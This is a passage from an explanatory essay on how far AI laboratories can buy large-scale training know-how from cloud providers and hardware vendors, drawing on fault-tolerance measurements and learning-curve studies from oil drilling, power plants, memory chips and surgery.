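# Buying operating experience for large-scale AI training from cloud providers and hardware vendors

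## What operating experience consists of, and which parts are for sale

Operating experience is the practical skill an organisation gains by running large AI training jobs. The leading laboratories built theirs over years of successive runs. A newcomer with money can now buy part of this skill, because cloud companies, chip makers and neoclouds (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) sell it along with the hardware. How much of it a newcomer can buy matters to any firm that wants to train its own model. It also matters for security, because a rival, perhaps one backed by a state, gains much more from stealing a laboratory's training method if it can hire the skill to carry the method out.

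### A training run and its recipe

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts in steps until the model predicts text well. At each step, the chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), take in a batch of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each next token. The software measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss) and calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce it (the gradient). The chips combine their gradients over the network, update the parameters and start the next batch. A month-long run can repeat this millions of times. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which a failed job can restart.

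For a large model, engineers have to spread this work over a cluster, a group of many servers joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job. They usually combine three ways of splitting it. Data parallelism gives each group of chips different text, tensor parallelism cuts single layers of the model into pieces, and pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs, points out that when the work is split, a fault in one server can disturb the whole run. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, according to figures collected in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

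Engineers can write down the recipe for a large training run, which consists of the model's architecture, the data mix, the settings, the schedule and the code. They also rely on tacit knowledge, which they have not written down and often cannot. Tunstall writes in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, the abstract of a lecture on training a model from end to end, that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper".

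Tunstall works at Hugging Face, which hosts and publishes open models and has backed the claim with an unusually frank account of one run. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how a team there trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 H100s for nearly a month. The full run needed three launches, even though the team had trained four earlier models or model families, had its own recipe from the last of them, and had tested its changes to that recipe on shorter runs of 100 billion tokens.

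A thief who took Hugging Face's final code would also get the repairs and avoid some of that trouble. This limits the argument from tacit knowledge, since code that has survived a full run contains a good deal of experience. But one of the faults came from how the company's shared storage handled a 24-terabyte dataset. A thief would have different storage and network cables and would share the machines with different users, and the stolen code would have no repairs for problems these caused.

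### The learning curve

Economists describe the gain from practice with a learning curve. If the first unit of some product costs c₁, the nth unit costs

cₙ = c₁ · n^(−b)

where b is a positive number that differs from industry to industry. To see what b does, compare unit 2n with unit n. The ratio of their costs is 2^(−b), whatever n is, so every doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by the same percentage. That percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate (AI engineers use the same words for an unrelated setting in training software). A learning rate of 20% means that 2^(−b) = 0.8, and b is then about 0.32. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64, the eighth 51 and the sixteenth 41. The standard example is aircraft assembly: as Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, puts it, the eighth plane takes 80% as much as the fourth, and the hundredth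 80% as much as the fiftieth. On a chart with logarithmic scales the curve is a straight line with slope −b.

Hugging Face calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. After four years the annual team has finished four runs and the quarterly team sixteen. At a 20% learning rate, the formula would put the cost of their latest runs at 64% and 41% of the first run's. These figures are only illustrative, because the 20% comes from airframes and it is not obvious what to count as a unit in training. The natural unit is the run when judging a run's health, but probably the fault when repairing machines. A large cloud company sees far more faults across all its customers than any one customer does. The commercial case for buying is that on some tasks the seller has much more experience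 than a newcomer.

The curve also does not prove learning, since it shows only that cost falls as cumulative output grows. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, recalls that Wright, the engineer who wrote the classic 1936 paper on airframes, avoided calling the result a learning curve and proposed three explanations for it. Costs can fall because suppliers deliver better equipment, or because a firm learns from other firms' output.

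### Five layers of skill

Operating experience has five parts: building and testing the cluster, detecting and recovering from faults, tuning speed, judging training dynamics, and deciding under pressure whether to stop, restart or change a run.

The operator builds and tests a cluster before any customer arrives. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, advise running a new cluster hot for three or four weeks at the factory, so that weak parts fail there, and then for another two or three days on site. Choosing the test takes judgement, because integrators like to use LINPACK, a supercomputing benchmark that hardly uses the network or the GPUs' memory, while training strains both. Dust that settles on the ends of the optical fibres in transit makes links drop in and out, and somebody has to know to clean it off. If the installer leaves out two pieces of networking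 software, each GPU sends data at 80 gigabits a second instead of 391, over a link that could carry 400. The cluster would still run, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

Faults that are immediately visible are easier to handle, but they are frequent. When a chip fails, the job stops, and a technician or a program replaces the server and restarts the job from the last checkpoint. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them from hardware, and 95–97% of the time spent on effective training. Llama 3's training had about 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, assuming eight GPUs per server, and a little over 90% effective training time. Operators seem to have improved, though the machines also differ, and perhaps the way interruptions were counted.

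The hard cases are chips that compute wrong answers without reporting an error, a fault engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* reports that Meta blamed it for six of the Llama 3 interruptions and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Patel and Nishball estimated in 2024 that Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches 95% of the common cases, and said the rest lead to "very long debugging processes and very angry customers". The operators of the 32,000-GPU job built their own tool, which trains a small job on one server at a time, using identical data and operations that always give the same output for the same input. Every healthy server must therefore end with the same checkpoint, so a server whose checkpoint differs is suspect. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, watches the loss and the gradients instead. In three months its system found 38,236 explicit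 failures and 5,948 with no clear error signal, but *The Ghost in the Datacenter* notes that by the time the loss jumps, the fault has already damaged the training.

The first problem in training SmolLM3 was a steep fall in tokens processed per second within hours of the launch. The team found that the drops matched spikes in disk read time. The shared storage was nearly full and kept evicting parts of the dataset during the run. They copied all 24 terabytes onto every server and kept a spare server loaded with the data, because copying it to a replacement took an hour and a half. The drops continued. The team then reproduced them on a single server, and on any server they picked, which ruled out the hardware as the cause. The remaining possible cause was the planned length of the run. The program that feeds text to the chips, which nobody had used for a large run before, was building an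 index that grew with the number of steps, and none of the short test runs had shown the problem.

Much knowledge about training speed has since been published. Hugging Face distilled more than 4,000 experiments on up to 512 GPUs into a free manual of nearly 100 pages, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. The manual probably would not have helped anyone find the growing index, but it saves newcomers a great deal of trial and error on how to split a model across chips.

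Judging training dynamics means telling whether a run is healthy from how the loss, gradients and other internal quantities behave. On the second launch of SmolLM3, the loss fell smoothly and training speed held steady. Two days in, at about 1 trillion tokens, the team compared the model's test scores with those of its predecessor at the same point. The new model's scores were rising, but they were lower than its predecessor's, even though it had nearly twice the parameters and better data. The cause was one line of tensor parallelism code that gave every chip in a group the same random seed, so pieces of the model that should have started out different started out correlated. Hugging Face credits early testing and the previous model's saved checkpoints for the catch. A team on its first run has no previous model of its own to compare with, and could easily have trained to the end without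 noticing the problem.

The team then decided to discard the trillion tokens of training and start again, reasoning that the finished model would otherwise perform like its predecessor and cost almost twice as much to train. Earlier, with the cluster reservation already running, it had chosen a quick fix instead, patching a data-shuffling problem in about an hour because a proper repair of the program would have taken longer and carried some risk. Rules of thumb exist for such choices, but the stakes grow with the size of the cluster. Two days on 384 GPUs is under 20,000 GPU-hours, while two days on the cluster that trained Llama 3 is almost 800,000, so whoever orders a restart at that scale has to be fairly sure it is the right decision.

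A very small team may have all of these skills. Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. That makes the skills easier to hire than the list of layers suggests, provided the buyer can find such people.

### What sellers offer in late 2026

The most basic product is a bare rented machine. CoreWeave (2026), the largest neocloud, lists "Bare Metal Compute", which gives customers direct access to servers that the company has built, tested and wired together. The customer gets the results of the first layer and uses its own staff for nearly everything above it.

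A managed cluster adds the software and staff that keep the machines working. CoreWeave's version centres on a scheduler, the program that decides which job runs on which server. *CoreWeave*, a review of the company by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that the scheduler gives a big training run top priority and fills the remaining servers with small experiments. When a server in the big run fails, the scheduler can evict an experiment and use its server as the replacement. Other programs test servers and queue repaired ones for return. CoreWeave charges roughly 10–15% more per GPU-hour than its direct competitors for managed clusters, and large customers pay it largely because they know what interruptions cost. SemiAnalysis also advises neoclouds for money, so its praise deserves some discount, and the premium customers pay is stronger evidence that the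 service is valuable.

Buyers can't assume that every managed cluster is like this. SemiAnalysis found in a November 2025 survey that companies renting out both Nvidia and AMD chips did much worse with AMD, where detailed monitoring and automatic repair were often missing. These companies lacked the operating experience with AMD chips that they had with Nvidia's, even though the same staff ran both.

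In more fully managed services, the customer supplies data and settings through a web page or a programming interface (API), and the seller's system does the rest. Amazon Web Services (AWS) comes close to this with its ready-made recipes for Amazon's own Nova models. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod features*, the customer picks a technique and gets a training set-up that AWS has already tested, on machines that AWS checks and repairs, with recovery software that restarts the job. AWS aims these recipes at developers "of all skill levels" and promises to save them weeks of testing configurations. The recipes also include speed tuning, at least for the models on AWS's list. A firm with a new architecture of its own, or a stolen one, would find no tested recipe for it.

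Chip makers sell cluster designs. Nvidia's SuperPOD reference architecture specifies how to wire a cluster. In the H100 version that Patel and Nishball describe, servers are in groups of 32, and each of a server's eight GPUs connects to a different switch so that their traffic does not collide. Copying the design produces a working network and costs about $318,000 per server, compared with $283,000 for a version that Patel and Nishball trimmed. Nvidia's cluster-management software had a list price of $4,500 per GPU per year in 2024, or $4.6 million a year for 1,024 GPUs, and Patel and Nishball thought a neocloud could do without it. A newcomer doesn't know what to leave out, as an experienced builder would, and so pays for the whole design, which may well be sensible.

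Vendor engineering support gives the customer time with the seller's own engineers. CoreWeave advertises support from the engineers who built its platform, which Nanos and colleagues report comes at no extra charge. It separately offers engineers who join the customer's team, for now under the heading of physical AI, which includes robots. Engineers who join the team are the only offer on the market that could in principle cover all five layers, because they can look at a loss curve and explain what it means.

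Data curation, the choosing and cleaning of training text, belongs more to the recipe than to operating experience, but sellers offer the two together. Hugging Face considers it by far the most influential part of training, and specialist firms such as DatologyAI make it their main business. Amazon's Nova Forge programme lets a customer mix Amazon's curated datasets with its own and start from a half-trained Nova model. The half-trained model is the more interesting purchase here because the customer skips the stage where the parameters are given their starting values, which is where SmolLM3's worst bug occurred.

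Vendors sell less help with judging training dynamics and deciding whether to restart a run. They do supply monitoring tools. AWS includes charting software to help developers spot runs that fail to converge, and CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases, whose dashboards many laboratories already used. Hugging Face also had good dashboards, but they did not reveal the problem when it mattered.

### Three ways experience reaches a buyer

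A seller can build experience into software, use it on the buyer's behalf, or teach it to the buyer's staff. One product may do all three, but each method leaves the buyer in a quite different position.

Buyers can get some operating experience in the form of software. CoreWeave's engineers learned that when several servers on one switch port report errors together, the switch is usually at fault, and that when an error follows a server to a new slot, the fault lies in the server or its cabling. Nanos and colleagues remark that such intuition "builds with experience", and CoreWeave has since written it into a program that makes the diagnosis automatically. Together AI, another neocloud, gave its customers specially written GPU code that sped up training by 10–15%. Patel and Nishball doubted that anyone could match it without a researcher like Tri Dao, who was behind it. In both cases, customers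 get the benefit without learning how to produce it themselves. Software can also be used on other companies' clusters, which helps a buyer who worries about being cut off, and CoreWeave has licensed its scheduler to customers who use it this way. But software goes out of date, since each new generation of chips fails in new ways.

When the seller supplies the skill, its technician replaces a failed server and the customer sees a short pause. This can save the customer a lot, because setup, debugging and unreliability all reduce goodput, the share of paid cluster time that produces lasting training progress. SemiAnalysis counted all three as costs of a rented cluster in an April 2026 comparison of providers. But the technician gets the practice. Patel and Nishball noticed that most users who came to neoclouds from large technology companies and national laboratories could not easily install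 a scheduler, because their old employers had a dedicated person for that. This is an analyst's impression that nobody has measured, but it fits what one would expect.

Splitting the work between firms can also hide problems from both. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a training cluster of 504 GPUs that several organisations ran together. A storage bottleneck appeared only at full operating scale, and the organisations could see it directly only because they had agreed to share their monitoring data.

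Teaching is the only one of the three that plainly leaves the buyer more skilled. The seller's engineers explain what they are doing, and the buyer's staff can do it themselves after the engineers leave. But an engineer on site may just do the work, and contracts seldom specify which it will be. Renting the lower layers may also be a quick way to learn the upper ones. A team that trains ten models on a managed cluster learns little about dusty fibres, but it gets ten runs' worth of practice at reading loss curves and deciding when to restart, and it gets that practice sooner because someone else looks after the machines.

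So a newcomer with a budget, or a rival with a stolen recipe, needs to know whether anyone will sell each layer and whether they will keep it after the seller leaves.

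## Studies of firms that hired experience in other industries

Economists have long studied industries in which one firm plans the work and pays another to carry it out. Oil companies, for example, hire drilling crews, and electricity companies hire firms to build their power stations. These industries have records of who worked with whom and how long the job took or what it cost. AI training has no similar public records, so the older studies are the closest available evidence of what a newcomer gains from a provider's experience.

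A plain learning curve counts only a firm's own output. A firm that hires help can draw on the helper's output as well, and one can write its effective experience as

E = own output + α × the seller's output

The weight α (alpha) is the value to the buyer of one unit of the seller's output, relative to one unit of the buyer's own. If α is 1, a newcomer that hires an operator with a hundred training runs behind it is as well placed as if it had done those runs itself, while if α is 0, it gains nothing from the operator's experience. The unit cost becomes c₁ · E^(−b), which is the basic learning curve with E in place of the firm's own output. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used nearly the same formula to measure how much chip makers learned from their rivals, and the version here adapts it by replacing the rivals with a paid seller.

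### Oil producers and their drilling contractors

In Texas, an oil producer decides where to drill, designs the well and writes the drilling procedure. A separate drilling company supplies the rig and a crew that works around the clock. A laboratory that has its own training recipe and rents a managed cluster is in much the same position as the producer. In *Learning by Drilling*, Kellogg (2009) asked whether a rig's crew gains experience it could sell to any producer, or experience specific to the two firms that worked together.

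The state regulator's records listed each well's producer and drilling time but not its rig. Kellogg identified the rigs from the weekly reports of a drill-bit maker, whose sales staff recorded where every rig was and who it was working for. The combined data cover 19,059 wells from 1991 to 2005, with 704 producers and 1,339 rigs. The average well took 23 days to drill. Drilling time is a good stand-in for cost because a rig typically cost more than $10,000 a day and engineers save money almost entirely by finishing sooner.

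Kellogg then split the experience of the previous two years into five parts: the producer's wells in the same field, its wells elsewhere, other producers' wells in that field, the rig's weeks with other producers, and the rig's weeks with this one. The regression also included a separate constant for each field, producer, rig and year, so that an easy field or a good crew is not mistaken for learning. If experience belonged only to the crew, a week with another producer would reduce the drilling time of the next well as much as a week with the current one.

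Kellogg found that a rig that stayed with one producer for a year could expect to cut its drilling times by 10%, compared with 3.9% for a rig that kept changing producers. The result barely changed when he gave each pair of rig and producer its own constant, so that the estimate used only changes within a pair. This addresses the objection that some pairs suit each other from the start, and so both last longer and drill faster.

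The extra learning that came from a producer and crew working together saved 0.88 days on the average well, a modest gain of about $9,700 at 2005 rates. The producer's own experience in the field saved about a day and a half. So even though these producers had outsourced all the physical work, they gained more from their own learning than from having a crew that knew them.

Learning rates in drilling are also far below the 20% of aircraft assembly. Kellogg's coefficients imply that doubling a rig's recent time with the same producer cuts drilling time by 1.7%, and doubling its time with other producers cuts it by 0.7%. Drilling was an old trade with little left to learn, so the ratio between the two figures is probably more informative for AI training than their size.

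One of Kellogg's alternative models has the same form as the formula with α. It adds a rig's experience with its current producer to its experience with other producers, giving each its own weight. In this model, a week with another producer is worth about 8% of a week with the current one, with a margin of error from zero to about 30%. The 8% is a rough figure because a more flexible model fits somewhat better, but it is the closest these studies come to an α for a hired contractor.

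Interviews with people in the trade suggest that the experience stays with the pair because the producer's representative on the rig and the crew's foreman solve problems faster if they have already been through a few together. Pipe gets stuck in the hole, for example, or the mud that the crew pumps down leaks into the rock, and somebody has to decide quickly what to do. Kellogg compares this with a theoretical model by Ellison and Holden, in which an employer cannot write down in advance what to do in every case, but can say what to do about a case once it has come up. Large training runs have the same kind of problem. When SmolLM3's training slowed down, the cause could have been the shared storage, the servers or the team's own code. A customer and a provider who had already traced one such fault together would presumably have found the next one sooner.

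The study has some weaknesses. Kellogg could identify the rig for fewer than a third of the wells with a recorded drilling time, though whether a well was dropped does not seem related to how long it took to drill. The data also track rigs, not people. The average crewman stayed about a year and foremen often much longer, so if the learning takes place between two people, the estimates are probably too low. Producers also chose their rigs, so pairs that never formed might have learned more slowly than the ones that did. The main finding remained in the version published in 2011.

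Kellogg did not observe what the rigs charged, so the study cannot show who kept the savings. The contractor can probably keep part of the value of its general experience, because producers know which rigs have good crews and those rigs can charge a higher day rate. CoreWeave's premium for managed clusters seems to reflect general experience in the same way. A producer and a contractor cannot take the gains from their experience together to other partners, so they can bargain over those gains at each contract renewal, which in Texas usually came after every well.

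Producers behaved as if some of that gain belonged to them. Kellogg studied 907 cases where a producer had two rigs in the same county and released one to another firm. If one rig had been with the producer for twelve months and the other for one month, the newer rig had a 64% chance of leaving first. Kellogg acknowledges that friendship between the two firms' staff would produce the same pattern.

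### Utilities and power-station builders

Building a power station is more like a large training run than drilling an oil well is, because it is one long, expensive project and the buyer may order only a handful in its lifetime. Joskow and Rose (1984), in *The effects of technological change, experience and environmental regulation on the construction*, analysed the costs of more than 400 coal-fired units that started up between 1960 and 1980. They made separate estimates of learning by the utilities, which ordered the stations, and by the architect-engineers, which designed them and oversaw construction. This separation is right because a single learning curve for the utility would be misleading when an inexperienced utility hires a firm that has designed dozens of stations.

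Joskow and Rose also looked at how often the finished units were available to run. In the early 1980s utilities stopped ordering supercritical units, which work at such high pressure that water turns to steam without boiling. Joskow and Rose attribute this mainly to poor operating performance and lower demand forecasts, not to high building costs. A study of construction costs alone would have missed the poor performance. Similarly, a training run can finish smoothly and still produce a disappointing model, as SmolLM3's second launch would have done if nobody had compared test scores.

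McCabe (1996), in *Principals, Agents, and the Learning Curve*, found that builders of power stations learned less when they served a series of different utilities. The study treats the utility as a principal, which orders the work, and the builder as an agent, which does the work and has interests of its own. McCabe's explanation is that designs varied between utilities, so much of what a builder learned on one station did not apply to the next.

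Kellogg cites McCabe's evidence that contractors on short engagements at nuclear plants were less productive than contractors with long-standing customers. But he notes that McCabe cannot tell whether learning caused the gap or whether the utilities differed in some other way. A well-run utility, for example, might keep its builder for years and also be an easier customer from the first day. Kellogg can separate these explanations much better because his oil data cover many wells for each pair of firms.

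Still, the point about design variation suggests when α should be high. A provider whose customers all train similar models on identical clusters would see the same faults repeatedly, and each customer would benefit from what happened to the others. Nvidia's standard cluster design and Amazon's tested recipes push the market in that direction. A laboratory with an unusual architecture, or a thief whose stolen recipe was written for another company's machines, is more like a utility with its own design.

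Payment terms also affect a supplier's incentive to improve. Many utilities paid on a cost-plus basis, covering the builder's costs and adding a fee, so the builder lost little when the work overran. McCabe finds that builders' learning declined in the late 1970s and 1980s as costs became more uncertain. Renting chips by the hour resembles the oil trade's day rate, which Kellogg calls essentially cost-plus. A provider that bills for every hour, productive or not, has less direct reason to reduce wasted hours. Repeat business weakens this argument. Customers watched drilling crews work on a day rate and would soon be choosing a rig again, and a large cloud customer can also see its own goodput and leave.

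### Chip makers and surgeons

Irwin and Klenow's study is the usual source for the idea that another firm's experience is worth about a third of one's own. Memory chip production is a standard example of learning by doing. When a factory starts making a new chip, it may throw away as much as 90% of its output, but with practice the waste can fall below 10%. Irwin and Klenow used data on quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory of a computer. They found an average learning rate of 20%. Each additional chip made by a rival added about 0.3 times as much to a firm's experience as an additional chip of its own, with no clear difference between rivals in the same country and rivals abroad.

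Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred each firm's costs from the market price and its share of sales, using a standard model of competition in which a firm with a larger share earns a larger margin. Under their baseline assumption about demand, a firm with 18% of sales has a cost 10% below the price. This cost already allows for the value of practice, since making a chip today makes later chips cheaper. The estimated weight on rivals' output falls to about 0.2 if demand is assumed to be less sensitive to price, and rises to nearly 0.4 if more sensitive. Their first method gave very uncertain estimates of the weight, so they switched to a simpler assumption about how costs fall. They note that the estimate is too high if this assumption is wrong. A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, accounts for firms selling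 several kinds of chip at once and finds smaller learning effects.

Each chip made by another company added about a third as much to a firm's effective experience as a chip the firm made itself. But the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so most of a typical firm's effective experience came from other companies. This is encouraging for a newcomer with hardly any output of its own.

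But the chip makers were not paying each other for this knowledge. It may have spread because engineers changed jobs or talked to each other, and Irwin and Klenow cannot tell which. They found no evidence that joint-venture partners learned more from each other than from outsiders, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. A paid seller has a reason to help that a rival does not, which would make α higher for hired experience. Irwin and Klenow quote Tilton, who wrote in 1971 that some know-how can move to another factory only with technical assistance from the firm that has it. Vendor engineering support is much like this assistance, which suggests that the one-third found between rivals could understate what a good service contract delivers.

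Engineers lose some of what they know about a process when it moves to a new site, even when everyone wants to help. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) finds that part of what they learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they developed it, and is effectively lost in the move. It also finds that learning comes from deliberate work on the causes of waste and does not follow automatically from volume. A provider that has run thousands of jobs but never investigated why some of them failed may therefore have less experience to sell than a buyer would infer from its job count.

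The most discouraging result for a buyer comes from a study of heart surgery. Many heart surgeons operate at several hospitals in the same period, so researchers can compare the same surgeon's performance across hospitals. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) measured performance by patient deaths. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of recent operations at that hospital, but not with the number at other hospitals. The paper offers preliminary evidence that the surgeon gets used to a particular hospital's assets.

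A literal reading of this puts α close to zero, even though the experienced person is physically present. Applying that reading to a newcomer would be a mistake.

The study measures how much a few more operations add to a trained surgeon's skill. A firm that has never trained a large model is closer to a hospital with no surgeon, which gains a great deal by hiring one, wherever the surgeon learned to operate. The result was also not statistically significant, so there could still be a small benefit. The finding applies more directly to an engineer hired from a leading laboratory, because some of the engineer's skill probably depends on the old employer's tools and will not show up in the first few months.

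Whether experience carries over to new technology matters as much as whether it carries over between firms. Irwin and Klenow found that practice on one generation of DRAM memory chip helped noticeably with the next in only two cases out of seven. Seven firms that had never made DRAM entered the market with the 64K chip. If training clusters are similar, newcomers are at less of a disadvantage whenever new hardware arrives. By contrast, *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that learning carried over between all generations of EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power, which would favour established firms. Both studies found that a firm learns mainly from its own production and less from that of other firms.

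### What the buyer learns when someone else does the work

The oil producers outsourced the drilling but kept designing the wells, and with each well they learned more about the rock and which drill bits and mud suited it. Experience in one oil field also helped them in others, about half as much as in the same field. They did not become permanently dependent on their contractors, which can happen when the seller's staff get all the practice. A laboratory that rents a managed cluster but keeps the decisions about its model should be able to learn in the same way.

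Some very small producers have no engineers, so the driller both plans and drills their wells. These producers resemble customers of a fully managed training service. Kellogg does not estimate their learning separately, but they probably learn little about design because they do none themselves.

McCabe cautiously suggests that learning may have shifted to the utilities as the builders' learning declined. If so, the shift might reflect the builders' troubles more than any success in teaching their customers.

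Spain's first nuclear plant is a more hopeful case for a country starting from scratch. It was the first American turnkey export, meaning that the seller delivered a complete, working plant. In *Learning by Doing*, an archival study, De la Torre and Rubio-Varas report that the project paved the way for the later growth of the nuclear business for both Spanish and American firms, even though a buyer could easily learn very little from such a contract. Spanish officials, experts and business leaders had built networks to collect and interpret what little information on atomic technology they could get. This is a single case with no comparison, and the Spanish effort may have mattered more than the form of the contract. A state that bought AI training services to learn from them would probably make a similar effort.

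Skill also fades without practice. Kellogg estimates that a well drilled a year ago added only 44% as much to a producer's experience as one drilled the day before, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the possibility that skill doesn't fade. Part of the apparent forgetting may come from changes of contractor, since a producer that loses a familiar rig also loses what it and the rig's crew had learned together.

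### A worked illustration

Suppose a newcomer is on its first training run and hires a seller that has done 63 runs. The first run would cost 100 without help, and the learning rate is 20%, the same as for memory chips. These numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of any real training run's cost.

If α is 1, effective experience is 1 + 63 = 64 units. That is six doublings from a single unit, so the cost falls to 100 × 0.8⁶, or about 26. If α is 1/3, effective experience is 1 + 21 = 22 units and the cost is about 37. A buyer that gets only a third of the value of each of the seller's runs still gets most of the saving, because learning curves flatten out.

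The newcomer saves less if the seller can't help with everything. Vendors sell little help with training dynamics and restart decisions, so suppose that half of the cost lies in layers where nobody sells help. That half stays at 50 on the newcomer's first run, however much the seller knows, and only the other half falls.

| α | Cost if the seller can help with everything | Cost if half lies in layers nobody sells |
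|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.08 (roughly Kellogg's rigs) | 56 | 78 |
| 1/3 (roughly Irwin and Klenow's chip makers) | 37 | 68 |
| 1 | 26 | 63 |

In the right-hand column, raising α from 1/3 to 1 saves only five points. Keeping α at 1/3 but hiring a seller with twice as many runs would save less than four. A second run of the newcomer's own would save about ten, nearly all of it in the layers that nobody sells. On these assumptions, a newcomer that has hired a competent operator should worry less about finding a better one than about reaching its own second run.

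The example's result depends mostly on the assumption that half the cost is unsold, and nobody has measured that share. The example also leaves out the seller's fee, and it treats a bad decision as an extra cost when it might ruin the model.

### Why nobody knows α for AI training

To estimate α as Kellogg did, an economist would need records of many training runs, with the customer, the provider, the hardware and some measure of how well each run went. Cloud companies hold some of this information and laboratories hold the rest, and neither has much reason to publish it. Even with the data, α would probably differ between kinds of work. A broken network link looks much the same regardless of whose model is training, so for repairs α may be close to 1. The meaning of a strange loss curve depends on the model, so experience with other customers' models may help far less.

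Software is the biggest difference from the older industries. A drilling crew can work on only one well at a time and takes its skill with it when it leaves, while CoreWeave's program for diagnosing faulty switches can serve every customer at once. That should make α higher for the lower layers of skill than anything Kellogg found in Texas.

For the upper layers, however, secrecy makes experience harder to buy. Kellogg found no sign that producers in the same field learned from each other, and was told that some put confidentiality clauses in their contracts to stop crews from passing on what they knew. An AI laboratory has at least as much reason to stop a provider's engineers from telling the next customer how the laboratory rescued a failing run. A provider that has seen many runs may therefore be unable to sell the most valuable part of what it saw.

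The oil study also suggests how much is lost by changing partners. A rig that had spent a year with one producer in one field was about 10% faster than a rig with no experience, but only about 3% faster once it moved to another producer in the same field. When Kellogg gave every combination of field, producer and rig its own constant, these estimates became too imprecise to tell apart. If cloud services work similarly, a buyer that has to keep changing providers, perhaps to hide its identity, would still benefit from each provider's general skill but lose much of what it and the previous provider had learned together.

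## Measurements of how much a skilled operator saves

Analysts and cloud companies have measured how much cluster time a large job loses to faults and how much of that loss a good operator prevents, which is narrower than α. Most of the figures therefore concern detecting faults and recovering from them, the skills on which providers compete most openly.

### What one failed chip costs

The chips combine their gradients at every step, so if one stops responding, the others wait until a timer runs out and the job fails. Engineers may at first see only that thousands of chips have stalled at the same exchange of data, and then have to find the machine that caused it.

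AWS's *Checkpointless training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* describes what happens after a failure when a job recovers from a checkpoint. The software in charge of the job shuts down every process on every server, including the healthy ones, and restarts them. The processes reload their code and find each other over the network, which can take tens of minutes on a large cluster. They then find and load the last complete checkpoint. The program that feeds in the training text has to find its place so that it doesn't repeat or skip any. The first training step is slow because the chips are still setting up their memory, and the job then has to redo the work done since the checkpoint. These stages run one after another, and the whole cluster has to wait for each to finish.

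Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026), in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, turn this sequence into a formula for what failures cost a customer in a month. If a spare server is already running and the job can restart on it, the cost is

G = {[t_id + t_chkpt/2 + t_init] · j + t_repair · b} · f · p

where

- t_id is the time it takes to identify the failure
- t_chkpt is the time between checkpoints, halved because a failure comes on average midway between two of them
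- t_init is the time it takes to start the job again
- j is the number of GPUs in the job
- t_repair is the time it takes to repair or replace the failed server
- b is the "blast radius", the number of GPUs out of action until then (8 in an ordinary server, 64 in one of Nvidia's newer racks, which work as a single machine)
- f is the number of failures in the month
- p is the price of one GPU for an hour.

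If no spare is ready, the whole job waits for the repair, so t_repair is multiplied by j instead of b. At $4 per GPU-hour, an eight-hour repair costs about $2,000 if it idles one 64-GPU rack and $131,000 if it idles a job of 4,096 GPUs. Experienced providers told SemiAnalysis that they keep 2–6% of their servers as spares for this reason.

Some software lets a job carry on through a failure without going back to a checkpoint. The formula then drops the lost work and the restart, and puts in their place the time to switch to a spare (t_failover):

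G = {[t_id + t_failover] · j + t_repair · b} · f · p

A made-up example shows how quickly the losses grow. Suppose a good operator takes 15 minutes to identify a failure and 10 to restart the job. The customer saves a checkpoint every half hour, so each failure also wipes out 15 minutes of work on average. The job loses 40 minutes per failure, which is 8.3% of its time if a failure comes every 8 hours. A poor operator takes an hour to identify the failure and 15 minutes to restart, so with the same checkpoints the job loses 90 minutes per failure. If a failure comes every 5 hours, that is 30% of its time.

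In this example, the slow response wastes more time than the extra failures. Losing 90 minutes every 8 hours would be 19% of the time, while losing 40 minutes every 5 hours would be 13%. A buyer who has to choose should probably prefer quick detection to slightly better hardware. The buyer also affects the loss by deciding how often to save checkpoints, because no operator can recover unsaved work.

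The number of failures depends on skill too. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release* (Vashishtha, 2026), an engineer's account of keeping tens of thousands of machines up to date, describes a server firmware update that stopped automatically after six days because too many machines in one zone had restarted badly. Those machines had been stuck for hours before the update reached them, because of a fault the team already knew about, and the update only made it visible. The team changed its check to exclude machines that were already unhealthy and finished the update nine days later. An operator without that experience could easily have withdrawn a good update and left the bugs it fixed in place.

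The goodput formula counts only interruptions, so by this measure SmolLM3's second launch wasted almost no time, even though it was discarded. A provider's goodput can therefore be excellent even when the customer's model is poor.

### Three kinds of provider compared

Nanos and colleagues applied the formula to a customer that rents 5,184 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for three years and uses 4,096 of them for one large training job. They compared a good neocloud ("gold-tier" in SemiAnalysis's ratings), a middling one ("silver-tier"), and a hyperscaler (a giant general-purpose cloud such as AWS or Microsoft's Azure). Each is a blend of several real companies. All three charge $4 per GPU-hour, so the differences in total cost come from factors other than the hourly GPU price.

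| Class of provider | How the job recovers | Loss to failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
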